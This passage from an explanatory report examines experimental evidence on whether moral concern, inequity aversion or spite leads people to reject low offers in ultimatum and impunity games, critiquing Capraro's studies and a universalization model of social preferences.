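The four averages are not equally reliable. If 7% of players chose the equal option when efficiency was described as nice, the 38% average comes from about 20 people. Capraro's regression implies a margin of error consistent with a group of roughly 20 to 35. With 20 people, the true average could be from about 31% to 45%, so the comparison that puts moral players above 41% is weak on its own.

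Capraro's preferred comparison has the advantage of much larger groups, of about 150 and 270 people. But moral players would make up less than half of the larger group, which would dilute any real difference between them and self-interested players. Allowing for this, the comparison is compatible with moral players setting thresholds anywhere from about 9 points lower to about 5 points higher than self-interested players. That range includes most of the 6-point gap that Capraro found when equality was nice.

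That gap is the strongest evidence against his conclusion. In the earlier experiments, few people chose the equal option unless it was labelled nice, which implies that about 85% of those who choose it under that label are moral players. If moral players set the same thresholds as self-interested players, as Case 2 requires, the whole group should average about 35.5%, half a point above the efficient choosers. It averaged 41%. For Case 2 to produce that average, the few inequity-averse players in the group would have to demand about three quarters of the sum.

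The three thresholds that come closest to all four averages, with more weight on the larger groups, are about 33% for self-interested players, 39% for moral players and 40% for inequity-averse players. This is close to Case 4, in which moral players reject about as much as inequity-averse players. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the fit is poor and depends on shares borrowed from other experiments, but they do not support the claim that moral preferences have no effect.

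The test of the difference between the two gaps does not help, because its margin of error is about 8 points either way. In Case 2, with a gap of 4 points when efficiency is labelled nice, the gap should be about 3 points larger under that label than under the other, while in Case 4 it should be 2 or 3 points smaller. Both predictions are well within the margin of error, so the p-value of 0.588 does not favour either case.

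We also can't infer much about what moral players believe from an average in this range. Suppose that every moral player acted on their view of what is right, that 72% of them demanded half, as in Capraro's survey, and that the rest accepted anything. Their average demand would be 36%, almost exactly what the supposedly self-interested players demanded.

### Self-interested players who turn down money

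It is a problem that a self-interested group demanded 35%. The people who chose the efficient option when equality was the nice choice had passed up the chance to be nice and kept 2 extra cents, yet on average they refused any offer below 3.5 cents. Evidently, someone who takes 2 cents in one game won't necessarily take 2 cents in the other.

The inequity-averse type is just as hard to recognize. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who compares herself with two others averages the gaps between their payoffs and hers. Suppose Anna hates being behind, so that an average gap of a dollar bothers her as much as losing 60 cents. If she chooses the efficient option, she is 8 cents behind the second person, which counts as an average gap of 4 cents and bothers her as much as losing 2.4 cents. She gains only 2 cents from that option, so she should choose the equal one under either label. The figures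 Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit ultimatum experiments imply that at least 40% of people should do the same. Only 6% and 9% did when the efficient option was labelled nice.

Most people who reject unfair offers therefore do not behave like Anna in the Trade-Off Game. Perhaps they mind being behind when a proposer has put them there, but not when they have chosen it themselves. Or they may dislike being behind but also want to be nice, so that the label determines their choice. Someone with both motives would not fit any of Capraro's types. They would count as moral in the Trade-Off Game and might then reject an offer because they dislike being behind.

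Capraro defends the assumption that motives are constant by citing research in which people who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others, including a 2014 paper by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand on the "cooperative phenotype". Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara later cited the same paper, along with a 2023 one by Chapman and colleagues, for the finding that ultimatum thresholds do not correlate strongly with generous choices in other games. The assumption is therefore least secure for thresholds, which Capraro wanted to explain.

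The offers people made as proposers cast further doubt on the types. When equality was nice, people who chose the equal option offered 46% on average and those who chose the efficient option offered 48%. When efficiency was nice, the figures were 50% and 44%. Only the first case fits, so the model implies that moral players offered less than self-interested ones. Yet 92% of people in the survey said that the right offer was half, and in the earlier experiments those who followed the label gave more as dictators. It would be odd if people who care about doing right were generous as dictators but less generous when the responder could refuse. More likely, either chance distorted these averages or following a label is a poor measure of the wish to do right in the ultimatum game.

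Capraro accepts that players may choose the nice option because they sense that the experimenter wants them to, and he counts this as a form of sensitivity to norms. This reply has the same weakness here as it does for the traffic lights, because responders in the ultimatum game get no hint about what the experimenter wants.

The design also does not justify the word "causal". Capraro randomly assigned the labels in the Trade-Off Game, but he did not vary anything about the ultimatum game that would make refusing seem more or less right. He observed a correlation between choices in the two games and used it to infer the thresholds of a type he could not observe directly. Even if moral players did have distinctive thresholds, the reason might be something else that distinguishes them, such as how much they need the money.

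### Spite and the 2-cent bonus

Capraro left spite out of the model and says that his design cannot separate it from inequity aversion. In the Trade-Off Game, a spiteful player chooses the equal option over the one that puts a stranger 8 cents above her, under either label. She makes the same choices as an inequity-averse player in both games.

This omission does not affect the question of whether moral players set different thresholds, because spiteful players do not change their choice when the label changes. But it does affect the other half of Capraro's conclusion, that dislike of inequality drives rejections. Players who chose the equal option could have set higher thresholds out of dislike of inequality, spite or both, and Capraro himself calls the omission especially important for responders. It would matter even more if Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe are right that, in their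 model, nobody rejects a positive offer without some spite.

The Trade-Off Game also had flaws, as Tappin and Capraro (2018) pointed out in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*. The efficient option pays the chooser 2 cents more, so researchers cannot distinguish people who want a larger total from people who want more money for themselves. The nice option is also always the one that changes the starting amounts, so someone who prefers doing something to doing nothing would look moral.

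The first flaw does less damage to the ultimatum experiment than to the original one, because Capraro deliberately combined the two motives in one type. Both predict similar behaviour for responders, since a person who wants the largest total never destroys it by rejecting an offer. But this makes the efficient choosers' 35% threshold harder to explain, because neither motive gives a reason to refuse 3 cents.

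Tappin and Capraro corrected both flaws. In their version the chooser gets 13 cents either way, and the second person gets 13 (the equal option) or 23 (the efficient option). Nobody starts with a particular allocation, and only one option carries a moral label, either good ("be fair") or bad ("be unfair"). Among 784 people, 69% chose the efficient option when the label favoured it and 40% when the label favoured equality. The good and bad labels worked equally well. As before, people who followed the label had given more in an earlier dictator game than those who did not. They gave 3.4 cents out of 10 against 2.4 when the label favoured equality, and 3.2 against 2.5 when it favoured efficiency.

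The corrected game would also have suited the ultimatum experiment better. About 31% of people chose the equal option even when the label favoured the other one, so a sample the size of the ultimatum experiment's would have had nearly 90 people in the group that probably had about 20 in that experiment. Tappin and Capraro did not include an ultimatum game, and they mention Capraro's result only as a sign that the moral account may not extend to every game.

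Capraro's study is a preprint, and he did not cite it when he returned to the question with Rodriguez-Lara in 2025. They used the corrected Trade-Off Game as a secondary measure, and this time people who chose the option labelled as moral set higher thresholds.

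## Asking people to decide by what is morally right

People who follow a moral label tend to set higher thresholds, but this is only a correlation, and whatever makes someone follow a label might also make her hold out for more money. A more direct method is to ask responders to do what they think is right and see whether their thresholds change. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara did this in the ultimatum game and in a game where refusing an offer cannot hurt the proposer.

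### A refusal that costs only the responder

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses it, but the proposer keeps his share. If he offers 25 dollars out of 100 and she refuses, she gets nothing and he still gets 75.

Someone who dislikes inequality has no reason to refuse here, because refusing widens the gap. Accepting 25 dollars out of 100 is worth −5 dollars to Anna, but refusing is worth 0 − 0.6 × 75 = −45. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting a share s of less than half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind, and refusing it is worth −α(1 − s). Accepting is therefore better by s(1 + α), which is positive for every positive offer, however large α is. A spiteful responder also accepts, since refusing only puts her further behind.

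Nothing in Ben's principle depends on what happens to the proposer, so he refuses 25 dollars in both games.

Anger could also lead to refusals in the impunity game, especially if the proposer hears about them. In the private version he never does, but a responder may still refuse because she is disgusted or too angry to care about the money. Someone who thinks that people ought to punish unfairness has a moral reason to refuse in the ultimatum game but not in the private impunity game. Some refusals in the private game are therefore not moral, and some people who reject ultimatum offers on moral grounds accept in the private game.

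### How many people refuse anyway

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2009) reports a series of such experiments. Between 30% and 40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer never learned of the refusal. Neither inequity aversion nor a wish to hit back can explain refusals in the impunity game. Yamagishi and colleagues propose that emotions such as anger and moral disgust commit people to behaving consistently, whatever the immediate cost, which preserves their integrity and reputation.

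A later paper, *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found much less refusal. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping 80%, without knowing which game they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game, and their frowns, recorded by electrodes on the face, did not predict refusals.

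Refusals were thus about half as common in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game in 2009, and about a fifth as common in 2023. The 2023 team points out that the 2009 experiments used hypothetical or preselected offers, so participants may have doubted that a real proposer's money was at stake. But the 2023 design may have discouraged refusals on principle. Each responder played 24 rounds of each game in alternating blocks, which made it obvious that refusing achieved nothing in the impunity game. Anyone who refused on principle also had to give up money again with every unfair offer.

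In the first of two experiments by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, the 819 people who played the ultimatum game set an average threshold of 3.96 cents out of 10, and the 723 who played the private impunity game set an average of 3.08. This drop is much smaller than the drop in refusals in 2023. The share who demanded exactly half was 49% in the ultimatum game and 32% in the impunity game. If everyone were like Anna, the average threshold in the impunity game would have been close to zero.

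Responders risked little money by setting these thresholds, however. A responder who demanded 5 cents could lose at most 4 cents by doing so, and 61% of proposers in the impunity game offered an equal split anyway. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara defend the small stakes by citing a 2019 meta-analysis that found no effect of stakes in the ultimatum game, but its title indicates that it concerns offers rather than rejections. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders do reject less often when more money is at stake.

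### Refusing money taken from a charity

People may also refuse an offer because of where the money came from. Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia (2018), in *The Role of Morals in Three-Player Ultimatum Games*, gave each proposer 9 euros and the option to take up to 5 more from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The proposer then offered the responder either 5 euros or 1. Responders knew how much the proposer had taken in one version of the game but not in another.

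Informed responders accepted 88% of 5-euro offers from proposers who had taken nothing, and 53% of those from proposers who had taken the full 5 euros. Uninformed responders accepted 94% of the offers from proposers who had taken the full 5 euros. Each responder judged every proposer in the session, so the percentage for each amount taken is based on only a few proposers.

Taking from the charity also made the split less equal, since a proposer who took 5 euros and offered 5 kept 9. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting that offer is worth 5 − 4α to the responder, where α measures her aversion to getting less than the proposer, so she refuses only if α is above 1.25. They estimate that about 10% of people have an α that high, but 47% of informed responders refused. Dislike of inequality therefore probably explains only a minority of these refusals, unless it grows when the money comes from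 a charity.

Refusals also rose with the amount taken. Casal and colleagues argue that someone who refuses immoral offers on principle should refuse as soon as the proposer takes anything, and should be no more likely to refuse when he takes more. This is true only if that person thinks taking any amount is equally wrong. Ben could think that taking 5 euros from a medical charity is worse than taking 1, and give up more to avoid being part of it.

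In a second experiment, 114 participants each played four games designed to isolate the motives for refusing. One was in effect an impunity game. The proposer could take 5 euros from the charity and split the resulting 15 equally with the responder. If she refused her 7.50, he kept his 7.50 and the charity got nothing back, so she could only be refusing to take part. In another, chance moved money from the charity, and a refusal returned it. In a third, chance created an unequal split, and a refusal made the payoffs equal. In the fourth, a refusal punished a proposer who had taken from the charity.

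Responders refused significantly more often when refusing compensated the charity or removed inequality than when it only kept them out of the transaction, as in the impunity version. The comparison with inequality is uneven because refusing cost 2.50 euros in that game and 7.50 euros in the impunity version. But refusing to compensate the charity also cost 7.50 euros, and it was still significantly more common than refusing in the impunity version. Few people seem willing to pay that much to avoid taking part when refusing helps nobody.

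In the terms used here, wanting the charity to have its money back is a social preference, because it concerns who ends up with what. The second experiment also tested only one kind of principle. The responder had received a fair offer, and someone who would accept 7.50 euros of tainted money might still refuse to let a proposer treat her unfairly.

### Moral questionnaires and thresholds

To measure moral preferences outside the game, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009. People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone cared for a vulnerable person. They use the same range to rate how much they agree with statements such as that people should be loyal to family members who have done something wrong. The items form five scales: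 care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

Participants answered the questionnaire after the games, so that it could not influence their choices. In the ultimatum game, each additional point on the questionnaire went with a threshold 0.20 cents higher (p = 0.018), with a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.37 cents. This difference is small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Even a two-point gap between people, which is large on this scale, would on average mean demanding only an additional 4% of the sum. In the impunity game, the threshold was 0.24 cents higher per point (p = 0.036).

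Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara expected moral preferences to be more strongly linked to rejection in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. They reasoned that spiteful people, who have no moral reason to refuse, would weaken the link in the ultimatum game but would accept any offer in the impunity game. The two figures hardly differ, so the questionnaire results don't support this expectation.

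None of the five scales, not even fairness, predicted ultimatum thresholds by itself. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara combined the scales into two groups. A one-point higher score on loyalty, authority and purity went with a threshold 0.13 cents higher (p = 0.027), while care and fairness together had no reliable relationship with thresholds (0.06 cents, p = 0.409). The two estimates differ by only 0.07 cents, well within the margin of error, so the data do not show that loyalty, authority and purity matter more than care and fairness in the ultimatum game.

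The contrast is much clearer in the impunity game, where people who scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity set higher thresholds (0.30 cents per point) and people who scored higher on care and fairness set lower ones (0.22 cents per point). Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara connect care and fairness with judging acts by their consequences, and the other three scales with following rules. The proposer keeps his money regardless, so someone concerned with consequences would see that refusing achieves nothing, but someone following a rule would refuse anyway.

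This interpretation fits the idea that respect for rules makes people refuse, which Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tried to test with traffic lights. But it is indirect, since no item in the questionnaire is about refusing money. The link could also have other causes. People who care about loyalty and authority may differ from others in income or politics, and the demographic questions covered only age and gender. Some people also tend to rate everything highly, and may choose high thresholds too.

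The Trade-Off Game measure gave a similar result and was linked to thresholds about equally strongly in both games. Like the questionnaire result, this link is correlational, but it is evidence against Capraro's 2018 conclusion because it comes from a larger sample and a better version of the Trade-Off Game.

### What responders believe is right

A general questionnaire can miss the relevant belief, which is what the responder thinks she ought to accept. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, asked about this belief directly. Their participants read a description of an ultimatum game over 10 euros and rated every possible acceptance threshold from 0 to 10 on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They rated each threshold by their own opinion, to measure their personal norm, and by what they thought most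 people would say, to measure the social norm.

About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory in Cologne and played the game and three others. Nobody had told them that they would face the decisions they had rated. The long gap made them unlikely to choose a threshold just to be consistent with an answer they remembered.

On average, people judged a threshold of 5 euros the most appropriate and a threshold of 0 rather inappropriate. This is a clearer norm for responders than Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had found. People's own views and their beliefs about society's view were almost identical on average, but individuals answered the two questions differently about half the time.

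Bašić and Verrina then estimated how much people's choices depended on their own ratings, on their beliefs about the social norm and on the money they could expect to earn. Among the 64 responders whose decisions stayed private, their own ratings predicted their thresholds (p about 0.015), while the estimate for social norms was smaller and not significant. When a responder rated one threshold a step higher than another, for example "appropriate" instead of "rather appropriate", her odds of choosing it were about 1.4 times as high, other things equal. In this group, one step affected choices about as much as 64 cents of expected earnings.

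They repeated the measurement with three more groups of 50 to 63 responders. The average of the four estimates, weighted by their precision, again gives odds about 1.4 times as high per step, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 1.6. In one of the new groups, the experimenters arranged the payments so that they could not connect any decision with a name or face, and personal norms still predicted thresholds. So responders were probably not just trying to look principled to the experimenter, which is a serious worry with the traffic lights and the Trade-Off Game.

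This is the best evidence that the people who refuse low offers are those who think refusing is right, but it does not show that the belief causes the refusal. Anna hates being behind, and she may have come to think that nobody should accept 25 dollars out of 100 because she would hate to do so herself. Bašić and Verrina considered the similar objection that people rate highly whatever they would most like to do. In one test, they looked at cases where a concern for money and social approval could not explain the threshold a person rated highest, and personal norms still predicted choices. But this test does not rule out Anna's case, because her dislike of being behind is neither a concern for money nor a concern for social approval.

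Another of their results makes it harder to explain the ratings by a dislike of inequality alone. In a separate study, 67 people rated thresholds in an ultimatum game where a random device set the offer. On average, they considered a threshold of 1 euro the most appropriate, and 0 more appropriate than 5. The payoffs are the same whoever makes the offer, so if people only disliked unequal payoffs, these ratings should have matched those for offers made by a person. People seem to think that a responder should refuse a person who treats her unfairly, rather than refuse unequal amounts in general. But anger at the proposer could produce the same pattern as a moral judgment, and we can't tell the two apart from the ratings.

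### The moral instruction

Questionnaires and ratings don't change what people think about while they decide. In their second experiment, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara told half of the participants to "please decide according to what you think is morally right" and gave the other half no instruction of this kind. The 1,030 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, played either the ultimatum game or the private impunity game in both roles, with 10 pence to divide. The table shows how responders behaved.

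| | Ultimatum, no instruction | Ultimatum, instruction | Impunity, no instruction | Impunity, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average threshold (pence) | 4.04 | 3.97 | 3.39 | 4.23 |
| Demanded exactly half | 47% | 50% | 37% | 56% |
| Standard deviation (pence) | 1.80 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.87 |

In the impunity game, the instruction raised the average threshold by 0.84 pence (p < 0.001). In the ultimatum game, the average was 0.077 pence lower with the instruction (standard error 0.148, p = 0.604). The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.37 to +0.21 pence, which rules out a rise of much more than 2% of the sum.

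The instruction works in the impunity game, where many people who are asked to do what is right think they should turn down a low offer, even though only they lose money by refusing. These people probably think the same in the ultimatum game, where refusing also stops the proposer from profiting. This is a reason to doubt that responders in the ultimatum game refuse only out of dislike of inequality, spite or anger, with no influence from moral concern.

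Another possibility is that responders in the ultimatum game already follow their moral views, so the instruction adds nothing. In the impunity game, they may set those views aside because refusing seems pointless, until the instruction reminds them. The thresholds fit this account. With the instruction, the averages in the impunity and ultimatum games were no longer significantly different (4.23 against 3.97, p = 0.167), so people demanded about the same whether or not they could hurt the proposer. The link between personal norms and thresholds fits too, because Bašić and Verrina's participants acted on their own standards without any reminder.

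However, the results would be the same if the two levels matched by coincidence. Suppose a responder refuses anything under 4 pence because she dislikes being behind, and her conscience alone would set the same threshold. Only her conscience gives her a reason to refuse in the impunity game, so a reminder could raise her threshold there. In the ultimatum game she would demand 4 pence with or without the reminder, even if she had no conscience.

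The instruction could also fail to raise thresholds if they were already about as high as people think they should be. Hardly anyone thinks a responder should demand more than half. This limit did matter for proposers, 81% of whom offered an equal split in the ultimatum game without any instruction. With the instruction, that share still rose to 89%, and the average offer rose by 0.16 pence (p = 0.092). Responders had more room to change, because only 47% of them demanded half. In Capraro's earlier survey, 72% of people had named half as the right minimum. If everyone with that view had acted on it when asked to, the share of responders demanding half would have risen by about 25 points. It rose by 3, and a rise of more than about 12 points is unlikely given the sample size. Either the survey overstated how many people hold this view, or many who hold it do not follow it even when told to.

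The instruction had less room to raise thresholds in the ultimatum game if the right comparison is what people did in the impunity game under the same instruction. Their average there was 4.23 pence, only 0.19 pence above the average in the ultimatum game without the instruction. An experiment of this size would detect a true increase of 0.19 pence only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of moral reminders on responders, but weak evidence against a rise to the level that people apparently thought right.

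The average could also have stayed the same because the instruction moved people in opposite directions. Refusing an ultimatum offer leaves the proposer with nothing, and Eriksson and colleagues found that many people object to reducing someone's payoff. A reminder of morality might lead some responders to demand half and others to accept anything to avoid harming a stranger. In the impunity game, refusing harms nobody else, so only the first effect would remain, which would explain why thresholds rose.

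The table offers only limited evidence on this. With the instruction, the standard deviation of thresholds in the ultimatum game fell from 1.80 to 1.57 pence. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this change, but it assumes normally distributed thresholds, and these bunch at half. The narrowing would fit a few people giving up very high demands and a few others giving up very low ones. It does not fit a split in which many more people go to the extremes. But if as many people dropped from 5 pence to 1 as rose from 1 to 5, none of the figures in the table would change. The experiment cannot detect such a swap because each participant made the choice only once, either with the instruction or without it.

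To reconcile the two experiments, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that the instruction mainly appeals to the values of loyalty, authority and purity, which were more closely linked to thresholds in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. But each additional point on those values still went with a threshold 0.13 cents higher in the ultimatum game, compared with 0.30 cents in the impunity game. If the instruction worked through those values in the same proportion, it should have raised ultimatum thresholds by about 0.37 pence, but the experiment makes a rise above 0.21 pence unlikely. These estimates are imprecise, so the explanation remains possible, but the result in the ultimatum game does not support it.

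An experiment that combined the two methods could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would first ask responders what threshold they think is right, as Bašić and Verrina did, and several weeks later give a random half of them the moral instruction. If people already follow their own standards in the ultimatum game, thresholds should match those standards equally well in both halves. If the instruction instead raises thresholds among people with strict standards and lowers them among people with lenient standards, thresholds should match standards more closely in the half that received it.

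## Whether moral concern only strengthens spite

Moral concern might never lead anyone to reject an offer by itself, but it might lead people who already want to reject to demand more. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe reach this conclusion with a mathematical model of the ultimatum game. In their model, only spiteful people reject positive offers, and morality amplifies their spite. How far the conclusion applies to real responders depends on what "spite" and "morality" mean in the model.

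### One utility function for two roles

The model adds universalization to Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. A player's utility is

U = (1 − κ) × (own money) − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead) + κ × (own money if the other player did the same).

α and β mean the same as before, but here either can be negative. Someone with a negative α is glad when the other player has more. The new parameter κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much weight a player gives to what would happen if the other player copied her. With κ = 0 the model is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's.

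Universalization requires a plan for both roles, so each player chooses an offer and the lowest offer she would accept before a random draw assigns the roles. Experimenters can run the game this way. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe think the model can also describe a player who already knows her role, since she may realize that she could have been given the other one.

Suppose the players divide 10 euros, and one of them would offer 3 and accept 2 or more. If both followed this plan, she would get either 7 or 3, which averages 5. When every euro is worth the same to her, any plan in which she would accept her own offer averages 5, and any other plan averages 0. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe instead assume that each additional euro is worth a little less than the one before. This makes an equal split the best plan to universalize, so players with a higher κ also offer more.

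They also allow players to be wrong about what others will do. If everyone guessed correctly, nobody would make an offer that the responder would refuse, so the model would predict no rejections.

### The threshold formula

Let w be the sum and y an offer of less than half, which leaves the responder w − 2y behind if she accepts. As long as her threshold is no higher than her own offer, changing it slightly makes no difference to what she would earn if the other player copied her. She therefore accepts when

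(1 − κ)y − α(w − 2y) ≥ 0,

which means that her threshold is

αw / (1 − κ + 2α).

This formula applies to a player who values every euro equally, and with κ = 0 it gives Fehr and Schmidt's threshold. The table shows the lowest offer out of 10 euros that she accepts.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.25 | 1.67 | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| α = 1 | 3.33 | 3.70 | 4.00 |

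With α = 0.25 and κ = 0.5, the responder gives her own money half its usual weight, so an offer of 2.50 euros is worth 1.25 to her. Being 5 euros behind the proposer lowers her utility by 1.25, so she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. A responder with no moral concern and an α of 0.5 would have the same threshold. In general, κ has the same effect on thresholds as dividing α by 1 − κ.

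If α is zero, the threshold is zero for every κ below 1. A positive α is therefore necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers, and κ only increases its effect. The exception is a person with κ = 1 and α = 0, who gives no weight to the money she actually receives and is indifferent among thresholds up to half.

Ben, who refuses low offers purely on principle, cannot exist in this model. His α is zero, so he should accept a single dollar.

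### Refusing what one would offer

The formula sometimes gives a threshold above the player's own offer. She must then either make the two equal or refuse offers like her own, which would earn her nothing if the other player copied her. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe give the example of a player with an α of 3 and 10 euros to divide. Without moral concern, she refuses anything below a little over 4 euros but offers whatever she expects to earn her the most. Once κ reaches 0.03, she raises her offer and lowers her threshold until they are equal, so moral concern leads her to reject fewer offers. The two also prove that thresholds rise steadily with κ only for people whose α is below a certain limit, and they believe most people are below it.

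Reluctance to refuse an offer one would have made oneself could help explain why intentions matter. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, responders rejected 2 out of 10 less often when the proposer's only alternative was to give away 8 than when he could have split the money equally. Take a responder with α = 0.4 and κ = 0.1. Accepting the 2 is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6 to her, so she refuses if she would have split the money equally herself. If the only alternative is to give away 8, she would probably offer 2 as well. Two players like her would then earn 5 each on average by accepting that offer and nothing by refusing it. With κ = 0.1, that difference is worth 0.5 to her. Refusing gains her 0.6 as the responder, or 0.3 on average given an even chance of having that role, so she accepts.

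### Estimates from eighteen games

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) measured α, β and κ in the same people. At Tilburg University, 136 participants played six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six simplified ultimatum games. They made decisions in both roles and said what they expected others to do. The researchers estimated the parameter values that best fit each person's choices, allowing for random error.

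In the simplified ultimatum games, the proposer could split 100 points, worth 17 cents each, equally or choose one fixed unequal split, which ranged from 60–40 to 85–15 across the six games. If the responder refused, both players got 10 points. Participants accepted 91% of unequal splits overall and 81% of the 85–15 splits, although refusing 85–15 would have cost them only 5 points and the proposer 75. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone with an α above 0.07 should refuse 85–15. The α values Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit earlier experiments put 70% of people above that level, but only 19% of participants refused.

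Hardly any participants refused a split that they would have proposed themselves. Among the 112 participants whose estimates were not extreme, about 8% of choices combined an equal offer with a refusal of the unequal one. The share that combined an unequal offer with a refusal rounds to 0%, whereas it would be about 4% if offers and refusals were unrelated. This fits universalization, but it would also fit a group of people like Ben, who think unequal splits are wrong and so neither offer nor accept them.

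If every point is worth the same to participants, the group estimates are α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. By the formula, a person with these values would refuse anything below 13% of the sum. Without universalization (κ = 0), her threshold would be only slightly lower, at 12%. If the value of money instead grows with its logarithm, κ doubles to 0.20, α is 0.13 and β is close to zero.

The estimates of α and κ also depend on each other. When Van Leeuwen and Alger left κ out of the model, their estimate of α fell from 0.16 to 0.06. In several of the games, universalization (κ) gives people a reason to cooperate and a dislike of being behind (α) gives them a reason not to, so a high value for one can offset a high value for the other. This may account for part of the 0.43 correlation between individuals' estimates of α and κ. It is therefore hard to estimate spite from these data without first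 settling on a value for κ.

Adding κ improved the fit to the choices the researchers used for estimation, but hardly improved predictions of the choices they had left out. A model with only α and β, estimated separately for each person, predicted 55.2% of the left-out choices correctly, and adding κ raised this to 55.5%. Self-interest alone predicted 48.8%. Adding κ improved predictions more when the researchers assumed logarithmic utility and sorted people into one or two types. They also selected the model that best balanced fit and simplicity for each of the 112 participants. The selected model included κ for 21 participants, α for 28 and β for 77.

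### The generous and the spiteful rejecter

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used these data to explain why, as Brañas-Garza and colleagues had found, some strict rejecters are generous as dictators while others give nothing. They suggest that generous rejecters have a high κ and a low but positive α, while spiteful ones have a high α and a lower κ. For example, someone with α = 0.125 and κ = 0.75 and someone with α = 0.5 and κ = 0 both refuse any offer below a quarter of the sum. If each additional euro is worth less than the one before, the first person gives away a good part of the money as a dictator, while the second gives nothing unless she also dislikes being ahead.

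Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept 96 of the 136 participants, leaving out people with extreme estimates or a κ below 0 or above 1. Leaving out negative values of κ probably makes the remaining group look more moral than the full sample. Of the 96, 91 fall into the region where a player's offer is at least as high as her threshold and the formula holds. The other five set an offer equal to their threshold. The classification depends on what the players are assumed to believe about others, but the paper reports similar results with other assumptions.

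They divided the 96 people into three types, two of which rejected some positive offers. The labels in the table are descriptive, and the last two rows show shares of the sum being divided.

| | Generous rejecters | Accepters | Spiteful rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| α | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| β | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| κ | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Predicted gift as dictator | 38% | 10% | 0% |
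| Predicted rejection threshold | 1.4% | 0% | 3.1% |

The model does produce one generous and one ungenerous type of rejecter, but they differ mainly in β, their attitude to being ahead. Generous rejecters dislike being ahead and spiteful rejecters enjoy it. Their moral concern, κ, differs by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe set β to zero in their main theoretical analysis.

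The estimate of α for the generous type is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero, in which case the model would predict that generous people accept every offer.

### Predictions far below real thresholds

The average predicted threshold across the 96 people is about 3% of the sum, while Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed 33%. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their prediction as qualitative and give three reasons for the shortfall: about a third of the sample have a negative α and so accept any offer, people tend to behave more generously when they do not know which role they will have, and games with only two options may produce fewer rejections.

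Their assumption about the value of money also lowers the prediction considerably. To compute thresholds, they let the value of a payoff grow with the logarithm of the number of points plus one, which makes the first few points worth far more than later ones and almost any offer worth taking. For a person with the average preferences in their sample, this gives a threshold of 1.4%. Van Leeuwen and Alger also estimated preferences on the assumption that every point is worth the same, and the linear formula gives 13% with those estimates. That is much closer to the observed figure, but still well under half of it.

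The linear formula cannot easily explain people who demand half, either. To refuse 4 out of 10, a responder needs an α greater than 2(1 − κ). The highest α among Van Leeuwen and Alger's 112 participants was 1.06, and that person would need a κ above 0.47, but the average was 0.13. Nearly half of the responders tested by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara demanded an equal split without any moral instruction. The stakes and the population were different, but the gap is too large for the model to explain how strict people are.

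### What the model calls spite and morality

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat a dislike of being behind as spite, because in both cases a person who is behind would like the other player to have less. Anna, whose α is 0.6, is therefore spiteful in their sense, even though she would not enjoy being ahead. In this report's terms, their result is that rejections require either inequity aversion or spite, and we cannot tell which from a threshold.

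Their other claim, that morality is not enough to make anyone reject, follows largely from how they define morality. Universalization gives no reason to refuse an offer, so only the term with α can favour refusing a low one. κ raises the threshold because the weights on actual and universalized earnings add up to 1, so a person who cares more about universalization cares less about the 3 euros she is offered. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's games, κ likewise reduces the value of the money a responder gains by accepting, and it gives her another reason to accept if she would have made the unequal offer herself. Van Leeuwen and Alger predict that a person motivated only by self-interest and universalization accepts every offer.

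Asking "what if everyone did that?" can lead to a different answer if proposers adjust to what responders accept. A responder might reason that if everyone refused offers below 40 dollars, proposers would stop making them, and if everyone accepted them, proposers would make them all the time. The model leaves out this adjustment because the imagined other player copies the responder's whole plan, including what she would offer as proposer. If Ben reasoned like this responder, he could approve of everyone following his rule of refusing, though not in the way the model describes.

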